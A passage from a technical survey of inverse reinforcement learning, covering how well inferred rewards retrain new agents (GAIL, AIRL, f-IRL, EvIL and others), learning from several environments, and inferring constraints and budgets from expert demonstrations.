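Inference improved the routes, but it reproduced only about half of the drivers' routes exactly. As with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, some of the shortfall is unavoidable when a method proposes a single route. The model also used travel times estimated from past traffic, while the drivers could respond to the traffic on the day. Long routes also make an exact match harder. If a typical trip involved 20 real choices, and matches were independent, the planner would need a 96.6% chance of matching each choice to reproduce half the trips.

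The number of states doesn't seem to have limited exact matches. They were about equally common in regions with few and many road segments, even though the study had fewer training trips than states. Each trip crosses many segments, and the features let data from one road inform predictions on others. The comparison doesn't separate region size from trip length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the horizon.

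The features mattered more. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network raised the exact match by less than one percentage point, while giving each segment its own adjustment raised it by nearly four. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The method gave that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistake and restored the route people took. This adjustment improves the match by correcting a map error, not by learning a preference that would apply to other roads.

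Barnes and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the method treated drivers' choices as partly random. Beyond that point, it assumed that drivers take the best route. With ten steps, the method gave the best matches and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL, which treats choices along the whole route as partly random. Accuracy for driving rose only from 50.1% to 50.3%, and they used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122), so the faster training is the better reason to use ten steps.

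## Training a new agent on the inferred reward

Google's route planner can compute the best path under an inferred reward because a road map shows where every turn leads. A walking robot has no such map and learns by trial and error, often over millions of steps. Retraining it from scratch each time the reward changes would be very slow, so most modern IRL methods keep training the same agent and adjust the reward as the agent improves.

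That jointly trained agent can end up matching the expert even if a new agent, retrained on the final reward alone, does not.

### How a good policy can come with a bad reward

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how newer algorithms train the policy. Older methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's and maximum entropy IRL, find the best policy for each reward before changing the reward again, so retraining is part of the procedure. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes only a small step on the policy after each small step on the reward. This saves a great deal of training, but removes the assurance that the final reward is enough to train a new agent.

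GAIL's reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the expert and not from the current agent. The agent receives −log(1 − D(s,a)), so it earns more for behaviour that looks like the expert's. With enough data, the best discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancies of the expert and the agent.

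Suppose the expert in the four-square grid goes up from A 70% of the time and right otherwise, and the current agent goes up 72% of the time. For "up", D is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.72), or 0.493, which gives a reward of 0.679. For "right", D is 0.517 and the reward is 0.728. The current agent goes up slightly too often, so "right" should have the higher reward. But a new agent that maximises this reward will always go right, which the expert does only 30% of the time.

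If the agent matched the expert perfectly, D would be ½ for both actions and each would earn a reward of log 2, so a new agent would have no reason to prefer either. For actions that neither the expert nor the agent takes, the formula gives 0/0, so the data don't determine the reward. By the end of training, the reward only has to correct the agent's current policy, which already contains most of the information about the expert.

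Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a later variant, includes the agent's own action probabilities in the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

When the agent matches the expert, D is again ½, so f must equal log π(a|s). This reward makes a stochastic expert's policy the only soft-optimal one, so in theory a new agent trained on AIRL's reward should learn that policy. In practice the match is only approximate, and many implementations let the reward depend only on the state, so it usually can't equal log π(a|s).

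A new agent begins by moving more or less at random, so it visits states that the jointly trained agent stopped visiting long ago. If the discriminator's recent updates used only data from a skilled agent, its rewards for those states may be wrong.

### Retraining tests from 2020 to 2024

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the reward separate from the discriminator, which is used only to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the agent does. The method then raises the reward for runs through states that the agent visits too rarely. Once the visits match, the reward stops changing but keeps its learned values, whereas GAIL's reward becomes flat.

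Ni and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each method was given one recorded expert run per body. They then froze each inferred reward, trained a new agent on it until the agent stopped improving, and scored that agent with the true reward. The table gives the scores as a share of the expert's, and the f-IRL columns are averages over three versions of the method.

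| Body | Maximum entropy, joint | Maximum entropy, retrained | f-IRL, joint | f-IRL, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Training a new agent on the inferred reward barely lowered scores, and in Ant it raised them. In HalfCheetah, a new agent trained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03, but the agent AIRL trained jointly with that reward had scored only 0.19. This result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of retraining. The scores measure only value, not whether the agents walk like the expert.

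Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, found a much clearer failure. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a wall while moving its gripper at a set speed. The method was given the reward for reaching the target and only had to infer the reward for speed, from 60,000 expert runs. The jointly trained agent learned to move at the right speed. A new agent, trained on the known reward plus the inferred one, reached the same target every time but didn't learn to move at the set speed. The same thing happened on two other tasks, and with a reward for the size of the arm's movements.

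The inferred reward for speed had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true reward. Shaping can lower the correlation without affecting the best policy, so that figure alone wouldn't prove the inferred reward useless. The new agent's behaviour is stronger evidence.

Sapora and colleagues found similar failures in Hopper, Walker, Ant and a simulated humanoid, with 100 expert runs for each. They trained new agents on the final reward of a GAIL-style method, in the same environments where the expert had given its demonstrations. The new agents earned a negative return in Ant and stopped improving well below the expert's level in the other three. Ni and colleagues succeeded with three of the same bodies, which suggests that how a method builds its reward matters more than the difficulty of the task, although the two groups' software also differed.

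Training the joint agent for longer can even make the learned reward worse for training a new agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from simulated judges' preferences between pairs of short recordings. In HalfCheetah, they varied the joint agent's training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training improved the joint agent but lowered the new agents' true returns.

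Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good recordings, so the comparisons contain little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which is what a new agent needs to learn. This is plausible, but they didn't see the same effect of longer training in a small grid.

A different test on a grid shows that retraining can fail even when the new agent learns perfectly. The grid had two rooms, and the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The joint agent rarely went outside, so the learned reward there was largely guesswork, and a neural network sometimes gave an outside square the highest reward of all. McKinney and colleagues computed the new agent's soft-optimal policy directly, so poor training can't explain the failures. Some of these agents did better than the joint agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

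### Making rewards that work for a beginner

McKinney and colleagues solved the problem in the two-room grid by training five reward networks on different samples of the data and averaging their outputs. Networks that give similar rewards in familiar states tend to make different mistakes in unfamiliar ones, so the average has fewer extreme values there. Every new agent trained on the averaged reward did at least as well as the joint agent.

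Sapora and colleagues combined averaging with two other changes. Their method keeps runs from all the earlier policies, so the discriminator is still trained on the mistakes of an untrained agent. It also periodically resets the joint agent to a random policy, but less often as training goes on. After each reset, the reward is updated for a while on an agent that is learning from scratch, which takes much less computation than full retraining in every round.

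They measured how closely the resulting rewards correlated with the true reward in the states the learner visited. With five discriminators and none of the other changes, the correlation was 0.14. Adding resets alone raised it to 0.63. The full method reached 0.67, but only 0.25 without resets. Making the reward network larger didn't help, so the original method probably didn't fail because its network was too small to represent the expert's reward.

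New agents trained on the improved rewards got much closer to the expert, but learned slowly in Walker and Ant. To speed up learning, Sapora and colleagues added a shaping term, which in theory changes how fast an agent learns but not which policy is best. They found the term by testing 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, training a new agent with each candidate and favouring the candidates whose agents learned fastest. With the shaping term, new agents matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and the humanoid. Although each run covered only part of normal training, the search took 19,200 runs per body, so it is practical only with a fast simulator.

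*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) avoids joint training altogether. It first learns a model of the expert's policy, then recovers a reward from it, and finally trains an agent once on that reward. The link between policy and reward is an equation for a soft-optimal expert with continuous actions:

∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a).

The left side is the rate at which an action's log probability changes as the action changes, and the right side is the rate at which its soft value changes. With β = 1, the two are equal because log π(a|s) and Q(s,a) differ only by V(s), which doesn't depend on the action. As with any soft-optimal expert, this leaves one unknown number per state. An advantage of this order is that the agent it produces has already been retrained, so its performance directly tests the reward.

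### Retraining tests from 2025 and 2026

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping, inferred rewards from ships' routes, froze them and trained new agents to reach destinations held out from the training data. The new agents reached 59.1% of these destinations with AIRL's reward and 59.2% with that of PEMIRL, which also infers a hidden context for the behaviour it observes. A random policy reached 8.9%, and PEMIRL's own jointly trained policy only 4.2%. New agents trained on PEMIRL's reward therefore did much better than its joint policy, which is the reverse of the usual failure. A joint policy's performance doesn't prove whether the reward is good or poor.

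GAIL's frozen signal did about as well, at 61.7%, although it should contain little information once the agent matches the expert. The agent probably never matched the expert closely enough for the signal to become flat. GAIL's results also varied more between repetitions than AIRL's.

Fitting the recorded actions well did not guarantee successful retraining either. The original implementation of meta-IRL, which learns from several related tasks, gave the recorded actions the highest probability of any method, but new agents trained on its reward reached 35% of the goals on average, with large differences between repetitions. Even the successful agents took less direct routes than the ships.

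*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward as program code and improve it through an evolutionary search. An engineer can read the code and look for mistakes before training an agent on it. Agents trained on these rewards performed well compared with imitation learning and with agents trained on the true reward.

*IR³* (2026) tests retraining on language models and measures how closely the new model matches the expert, which is also a language model. The method infers a reward by contrasting the expert's outputs with those of a baseline model. The table compares a model trained on that reward with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's outputs and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the expert's outputs over the baseline's without learning a separate reward.

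| Model | KL divergence from the expert | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's outputs | 0.0442 | 3.78 |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 |

Training on the inferred reward removed about half of the baseline's divergence from the expert, while DPO removed about 60%. Going through a reward was therefore somewhat less accurate, but it gives the engineer a reward to inspect, which is the purpose of the method.

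Fine-tuning raised the true reward a great deal but hardly reduced the divergence. This may be partly because the divergence in the table averages over the new model's outputs, so it penalises outputs that the expert would rarely produce, whereas fine-tuning mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs that the expert did produce.

### With and without an obstacle

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (*BC-IRL*, 2023) ran one of the few retraining tests that has versions with and without an obstacle. In the test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. Their method, BC-IRL, lets the agent take a learning step on the current reward, then measures how far its actions are from the expert's. The method calculates how a slightly different reward would have changed that step, and adjusts the reward to bring the actions closer to the expert's.

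They compared it with AIRL, f-IRL, exact maximum entropy IRL and guided cost learning, an approximate maximum entropy method. The table gives each agent's average final distance from the goal. "Retrained" agents started where the demonstrations did, and "new starts" agents were retrained from different places.

| Method | Open: joint | Open: retrained | Open: new starts | Obstacle: joint | Obstacle: retrained | Obstacle: new starts |
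| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 | none | 1.07 | 0.83 |

Guided cost learning is the clearest example of a good policy with a bad reward. On the open plane, its joint agent finished at the goal, but its retrained agent finished further away than any other in the table, even with no obstacle in the way.

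AIRL had a milder problem with new starts. Its reward was high along the demonstrated paths, which formed an X through the goal, and low everywhere else, so it gave little guidance to an agent that started away from the X. With three times as much training, the agent's distance fell to 0.08. A retraining test with a fixed amount of training can therefore make a reward look wrong when it is only slow to learn from.

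With the obstacle, every joint agent did worse, and so did every retrained agent except the one from guided cost learning, which had already failed without it. BC-IRL's retrained agent worsened from 0.03 to 0.62. But the obstacle test also used runs of 50 steps instead of 5, 100 demonstrations instead of 4, and one starting corner instead of four. Each method had only three repetitions, and BC-IRL's 0.62 has a standard error of 0.60. The result fits the idea that obstacles make retraining harder, but it doesn't separate the obstacle's effect from that of the longer runs. A cleaner test would add the obstacle and change nothing else.

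Szot and colleagues also trained agents on two handwritten rewards in the obstacle task. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal got no closer to it, while agents rewarded for each bit of progress did better than those trained on the inferred reward. So part of the difficulty is learning by trial and error, since even a correct reward can fail if the agent never reaches the goal by chance.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, used a planner instead of trial and error. A simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target between four boxes. The expert's path minimised a reference cost, which works like a negative reward and was made up of 37 weighted features, such as the distance from each box. The method learned weights for the same features from that one path, so the correct cost was among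 those it could learn.

In the original layout, the path planned with the learned cost scored about 14% worse than the expert's under the reference cost. When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the target, the two costs produced clearly different paths, and the learned path scored twice as badly as the reference path. However, the learned path avoided the boxes, while the reference path hit them. The reference weights had been tuned for the first layout and discouraged collisions without ruling them out, so an agent that copied the expert's preferences exactly would also have hit the boxes.

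This experiment shows that two costs can give similar paths in one layout and very different ones in another. It doesn't show that the boxes caused the difference, because the target also moved and only one new layout was tested. The same study's tests with a moving point suggest that the number of obstacles alone is a poor predictor of how much worse the learned path will be than the expert's. Under the reference cost, it was 1% worse with one obstacle, 19% worse with four and 13% worse with five. The runs with one obstacle were also shorter, which may have affected the comparison.

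### Learning from several environments

Obstacles can also make inference easier. In the four-square grid, an expert who goes right from B may be trying to reach the goal or may simply earn a reward for that move, and no number of runs from A can distinguish the two. If a wall separates B from G, a single run is enough, because only an expert who wants the goal goes round by C.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh assume that a person brings the same unknown reward to every task, and that each task adds a known reward of its own. A driver, for example, cares about courtesy whether parking or overtaking. A well-chosen series of tasks can identify the unknown reward, though no single task can.

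In their construction, the expert in each state can either stay there forever or move to a reference state with zero reward and stay there. The expert stays in the original state if the unknown reward plus the task's reward is above zero. Suppose the unknown reward in some state is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

1. The task adds 0. The expert stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0.
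2. The task adds −0.5. The expert leaves, so it is at most 0.5.
3. The task adds −0.25. The expert stays, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each task halves the range, and seven are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. The search runs in all states at once, so a larger world doesn't need more tasks.

Each extra task also halves the threshold 2ε/(1−γ), where ε bounds the error in the inferred reward. An exact planner is sure to copy the expert wherever the action gap exceeds this threshold. With enough tasks, it will copy every choice where the expert has a strict preference, in any environment, but it may still choose differently when actions are tied. This requires that the observer be free to invent tasks and that the expert act optimally in all of them.

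If the observer can't choose the tasks, the reward may never become clear, since the same task could come up every time. But then the observer can repeat what it saw the expert do. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm for the general case that keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever the resulting policy loses more than ε, the expert demonstrates a better one, which rules out about half of the region. The number of such mistakes is at most

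2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of unknown reward weights. With 10 weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that any algorithm must make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments that someone could build. In their maze, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids squares of lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always goes to the same goal, so the observer never learns about the other two. Their method places obstacles to create the maze in which a policy based on current beliefs would fall furthest short, on average, of the best policy for each reward that is still plausible. After three mazes, with two runs in each, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava.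 Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all the goals and sometimes left no way through the maze.

They also tested retraining in environments the expert never entered, with different walls, gravity or body shapes. Three methods based on AIRL each learned from 50 expert runs, and a new agent then trained on the inferred reward in each test environment. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is the expert's. The cloned policy had no further training.

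| Source of the demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several environments, chosen by the method | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Several environments, chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Inferring the reward from several environments gave better results than using one in nearly every case, but choosing the environments carefully was clearly better than choosing them at random only in the maze and Swimmer. Even with the best rewards, new agents performed well below the expert. In Swimmer, a simple clone of the expert outperformed all of them because the expert's movements worked almost unchanged in the new conditions.

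Ni and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they inferred a reward from an ordinary Ant and used it to train an Ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. The new agent learned to move forward and scored 141, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the ordinary Ant scored −30.

Variety among tasks also fixed the reward for speed that had failed on its own task. When Glazer and colleagues used five targets for the same task, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. Agents with no reward for speed reached about 40% on the task where Glazer and colleagues measured this, so the new agents had probably learned little from the inferred reward that carried over to other tasks.

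The next experiment used six different tasks with five targets each. On a task outside this set, a new agent moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent without the inferred reward. The inferred reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. When there was only one task, the discriminator could rely on details of that task, but the six tasks had little in common except the speed.

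## Experts who obey constraints

Avoiding the boxes was only a preference for Mehrdad and colleagues' simulated arm, but for some experts it would be a rule. In that case, whether a new agent acts like the expert depends on how the engineer represents the rule.

A wall that stops the agent is part of the transitions, so the reward needs no change, as in the four-square grid. The transitions do allow the agent to cross a flower bed it must avoid, but a large enough penalty in the reward keeps a planner out. If moves are deterministic, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can always stay out, any penalty above 1/(1−γ) is enough, because no shortcut can earn more than that. With γ = 0.99, the penalty must be above 100 to meet this bound. If an action leads into the flower bed only 1% of the time, ruling it out may take a penalty 100 times larger.

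*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which carry a penalty that the agent tries to keep low. In its grids, the penalty is 50 for each forbidden state, action and feature. With β = 1, a soft-optimal agent that loses 50 by crossing the flower bed does so less than once in 10²¹ choices, so a soft constraint can work as a hard one in practice.

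A penalty inferred from one task may be too small for another. Suppose an expert who never steps on flowers is heading for a gate worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Crossing the flower bed takes two moves, for a value of 0.9, and walking round it takes four, for 0.729. Any penalty above 0.171 for crossing explains why the expert walks round, so a method might return 0.2. If the only way round later takes eight moves, walking round is worth 0.478 and crossing is worth 0.7 after the penalty, so the retrained agent crosses the flower bed, while the expert would still walk round.

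### A budget that no reward can replace

A budget limits total cost without forbidding any single action. A delivery firm might let its vans use toll roads as long as the average toll per trip stays below £2. A constrained Markov decision process describes such problems by giving each action a cost as well as a reward. The best policy has the highest value among those whose expected cost stays within the limit. Forbidding a square is the special case in which entering it costs 1 and the limit is 0.

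Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. The best policy takes A 30% of the time.

An engineer might replace the limit with a penalty c for each unit of cost, which makes A worth 1 − c and B worth 0. A planner then always takes A if c is below 1 and never takes it if c is above 1. At exactly 1 the actions tie, so taking A 30% of the time is optimal, but so is taking it every time. No other reward does better, because a randomising expert's policy is optimal only if the actions tie. A planner that breaks the tie at random has an average cost of 0.5, well over the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this example with a limit of 0.75.

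In a larger problem, a planner may still reproduce most of the expert's policy. An optimal policy solves a linear program over occupancies, and each budget adds one constraint. With a single budget, there is therefore an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. In a task with 100 states, a planner with the right penalty on spending might match the expert in 99 of them and still far exceed the budget, if the expert randomises in the remaining state to limit an action that uses much of the budget.

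An expert can also keep to the budget without randomising, by taking A in the first three of every ten steps. If the state includes a counter for these steps, the copying reward makes this the only optimal policy. But the observer has to know that the expert is counting.

A soft-optimal agent can take A 30% of the time without a counter if the reward for A is β log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85β, below the reward for B. This reward reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly, but it ranks B above A even though the expert prefers A. If the limit falls to 0.1, the agent still takes A 30% of the time, which is three times the limit. If the limit is removed, the expert takes A every time, but the agent's behavior stays the same.

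### When the observer knows the limit

An observer who knows the budget can plan with it instead of building it into the reward. This helps, but many different rewards still fit the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with β = 0.1 and would take A almost every time, but a limit holds it to 30%. Any reward that puts A no more than 0.085 below B explains this behavior, because without the limit the agent would take A at least 30% of the time. The observer might therefore settle on equal rewards for A and B.

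| Limit on average cost | Expert takes A | Agent with budget hidden in reward | Agent with equal rewards and known limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.3 (as observed) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 30% | 50% |

The agent that knows the limit never exceeds it, but it doesn't fully use a looser one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this ambiguity is general. If a soft-optimal expert has used up a budget, the observer can add any positive multiple of that budget's cost to the reward, and the expert's policy remains optimal under the same limit. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from reward shaping.

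"Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that inferred rewards lead to the right policy under every cost budget and under small changes to the transitions only if each one equals the true reward up to an added constant. This never happens when there is more than one state and every action in every state can have its own reward. It can happen when the candidate rewards are weighted sums of a few features. It is enough that no such sum, other than zero, equals a shaping term plus a combination of the costs. An engineer who knows the transitions and the costs can check this before collecting any data.

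Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 squares, where each move had a 10% chance of ending in a random neighbouring square. Two squares carried a reward, and the soft-optimal expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The observer knew the expert's exact occupancies. The table gives the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's occupancies and the retrained agent's. This sum can't exceed 2.

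| Inference | Squares that may carry a reward | Same budgets | Budgets removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints known | 20 on the border | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| Constraints known | All 36 | under 0.00001 | 0.021 |
| Constraints ignored | 20 on the border | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Constraints ignored | All 36 | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

Only the border rewards met the condition, and they gave a nearly perfect match in both settings when the observer knew the constraints. When the observer ignored the constraints, border rewards did poorly even under the original budgets, because they couldn't penalise the restricted areas. Rewards on all 36 squares can penalise those areas, and in theory they include one that matches the expert exactly, so the remaining mismatch of 0.0093 probably comes from the numerical search. The reward it found failed once the budgets were removed, because it still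 penalised squares that the expert was now free to enter.

With a finite number of recorded runs, their guarantee is weak. For 36 features of size at most 1 and β = 1, the bound requires about nine million runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the action probabilities in a typical state differ from the expert's by no more than 0.1 in total. In their tests, the policy error fell towards zero as they increased the number of runs from 10 to 10,000.

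### Inferring the constraint itself

Often the observer knows the expert's goal but not the constraints the expert obeys. Many combinations of reward and constraints explain the same behaviour. Methods for this problem therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the recordings (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

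*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from the probabilities that the maximum entropy model gives to runs under the known reward. A constraint removes every run that breaks it. If those runs had total probability q, each remaining run becomes 1/(1−q) times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any recorded run.

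Scobee and Sastry's algorithm forbids one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that removes the largest share of the predicted runs. After two rounds, it has removed at least 75% as much as the best possible pair of constraints would. After any number of rounds, it has removed at least 63% as much as the best set of that many constraints would. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between recorded and predicted runs by no more than a chosen threshold. The reduction is −log(1−q), where q is the share of predicted runs that the constraint removes, so with their preferred threshold of 0.1, a constraint must remove at least 9.5% of the predicted runs.

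In the four-square grid, suppose the model allows only the two shortest routes from A, and the observer records one run, through C. Forbidding B removes half the predicted runs and lowers the divergence by 0.69, so the algorithm forbids B. If the expert chose its route by tossing a coin, this constraint is false. More runs would probably reveal the mistake, since after five runs in total there is a 94% chance that the expert has used both routes.

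If an expert always goes through C out of habit, the learner can mistake the habit for a constraint. This false constraint makes the retrained agent take the expert's route every time, which the true reward alone couldn't ensure. The error does harm only when the task changes, for instance if the goal moves to B.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with diagonal moves, where the agent tries to take a short path from one bottom corner to the other. The true constraints forbade some squares, one feature and some moves. From 100 recorded runs, the algorithm correctly identified some constraints of each type but missed others. One missed constraint banned moving diagonally up and left. Agents crossing to the right would rarely make that move anyway, so its absence from the recordings was no evidence that it was forbidden.

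False constraints became less common with more recorded runs and more common with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten runs and a very low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false, but checking only behaviour would not have revealed this because the predicted runs matched the recorded ones very closely.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor they divided into one-foot squares. They had already inferred a reward for short paths from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares as constraints, because those were enough to make the others unlikely to be on anyone's path. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold could have marked the rest of the obstacle, but might also have marked more empty squares. The results show where the algorithm placed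 its constraints, but not how often a retrained agent would follow a particular volunteer's path.

The method requires every recorded run to obey the rules, since one run across a forbidden square is enough to hide the constraint there.

### Constraints for robots

Checking every state separately is impossible for a robot with continuous movements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of constraints with a neural network that estimates whether a state and action are allowed. An agent learns to collect the known reward while obeying the current network. The method then adjusts the network to forbid more of what the agent does and the expert doesn't, with a penalty for forbidding too much. It doesn't require known transitions.

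One test used a track with golden tiles that gave a reward of 3 each time the agent drove onto one. The expert went round the track as the designers intended, while an agent without constraints earned more by driving on and off a single tile. Two other tests used the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which move more easily backwards but weren't allowed beyond a line behind the start. In all three tests, agents trained with the inferred constraints earned as much reward as the expert. The tests measured only reward and rule-breaking, so the agents may have moved quite differently from the expert.

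A simpler approach, which added a penalty learned by a GAIL-style discriminator to the known reward, did equally well. The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues applied the Ant's constraints to new agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle. The new agents performed as well as an expert only with the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' own method. With the GAIL-style penalty, they broke no rules but earned less than agents that ignored the rules, probably because the penalty forbade too much.

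Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why this happens so easily in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. A soft-optimal learner visits every state it can reach, so the constraint that best separates it from the expert forbids every state the expert didn't visit. This is harmless if the new agent only has to repeat the expert's task, but it needlessly blocks other tasks.

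They propose recording experts who pursue different goals under the same rules. They tested this in a maze whose walls the simulated Ant could walk through for a penalty. From one task, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the real walls, and the agents matched the experts' reward and level of rule-breaking.

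Guaranteeing recovery of the exact constraint takes a far more varied set of experts. Kim, Swamy and colleagues' sufficient condition is to have as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, with each expert limited by the constraint. On a grid of 36 squares with four actions, that is 144 experts. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that aims to use fewer demonstrations by choosing the start and goal of each one to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

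A method that finds the right constraint may still not reproduce the expert. In another test, Kim, Swamy and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions. The method didn't recover the exact constraint, but the new agent earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. They intended this, since their method looks for the best policy that is at least as safe as the expert's, but it means the agent didn't copy the expert's mistakes.

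An expert with a budget sometimes takes the costly action, so this case requires a different method. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* again assumes a known reward, and infers costs that the expert keeps within a limit on average. It adjusts the costs until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. In the two-action example, if A has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.3, the only optimal policy is to take A 30% of the time. No reward alone can make that the only optimal policy. A cost of 10 with a limit of 3 gives the same result, so the scale of the cost is arbitrary.

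### What the learned constraint depends on

An inferred constraint may describe the expert's abilities as well as the rules. Suppose a driver can reduce speed by only one square per step. From a speed of three, the car covers two more squares, then one, and then stops, so a careful driver never goes that fast with fewer than three free squares before a wall. An observer who sees only safe driving can't tell whether the rule forbids hitting the wall or forbids going at speed three that close to it.

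In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference finds the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. The proof assumes an exact solver and an expert random enough to visit every safe state.

An expert who avoids all failures must also avoid every state that leads inevitably to one. A rule against all these states therefore has the same best policies as a rule against the failures alone. Learning the broader rule does not make the expert's policy harder to reproduce in the original system. But which states lead inevitably to failure depends on the system's transitions, so the rule may be wrong for an agent with other abilities.

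Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They inferred a constraint for each car from demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. The agile car's constraint was close to the obstacle itself, while the less agile car's covered a larger area. Both constraints resembled the tubes they had calculated directly, and most of the errors were probably in places that few demonstrations reached.

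From this they predict how a constraint will transfer between systems. An agile car with a clumsy car's constraint will be too cautious, avoiding places where it could easily have stopped. A constraint from a car agile enough to avoid the obstacle at the last moment transfers well, because it contains only the obstacle. A constraint from a moderately agile car makes a clumsier car too cautious, because the clumsier car must avoid every state from which it can't help entering the other car's forbidden area. Qadri and colleagues suggest inferring constraints from several systems and forbidding only what all of them forbid, but leave this for future work.

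### One reward or a separate constraint

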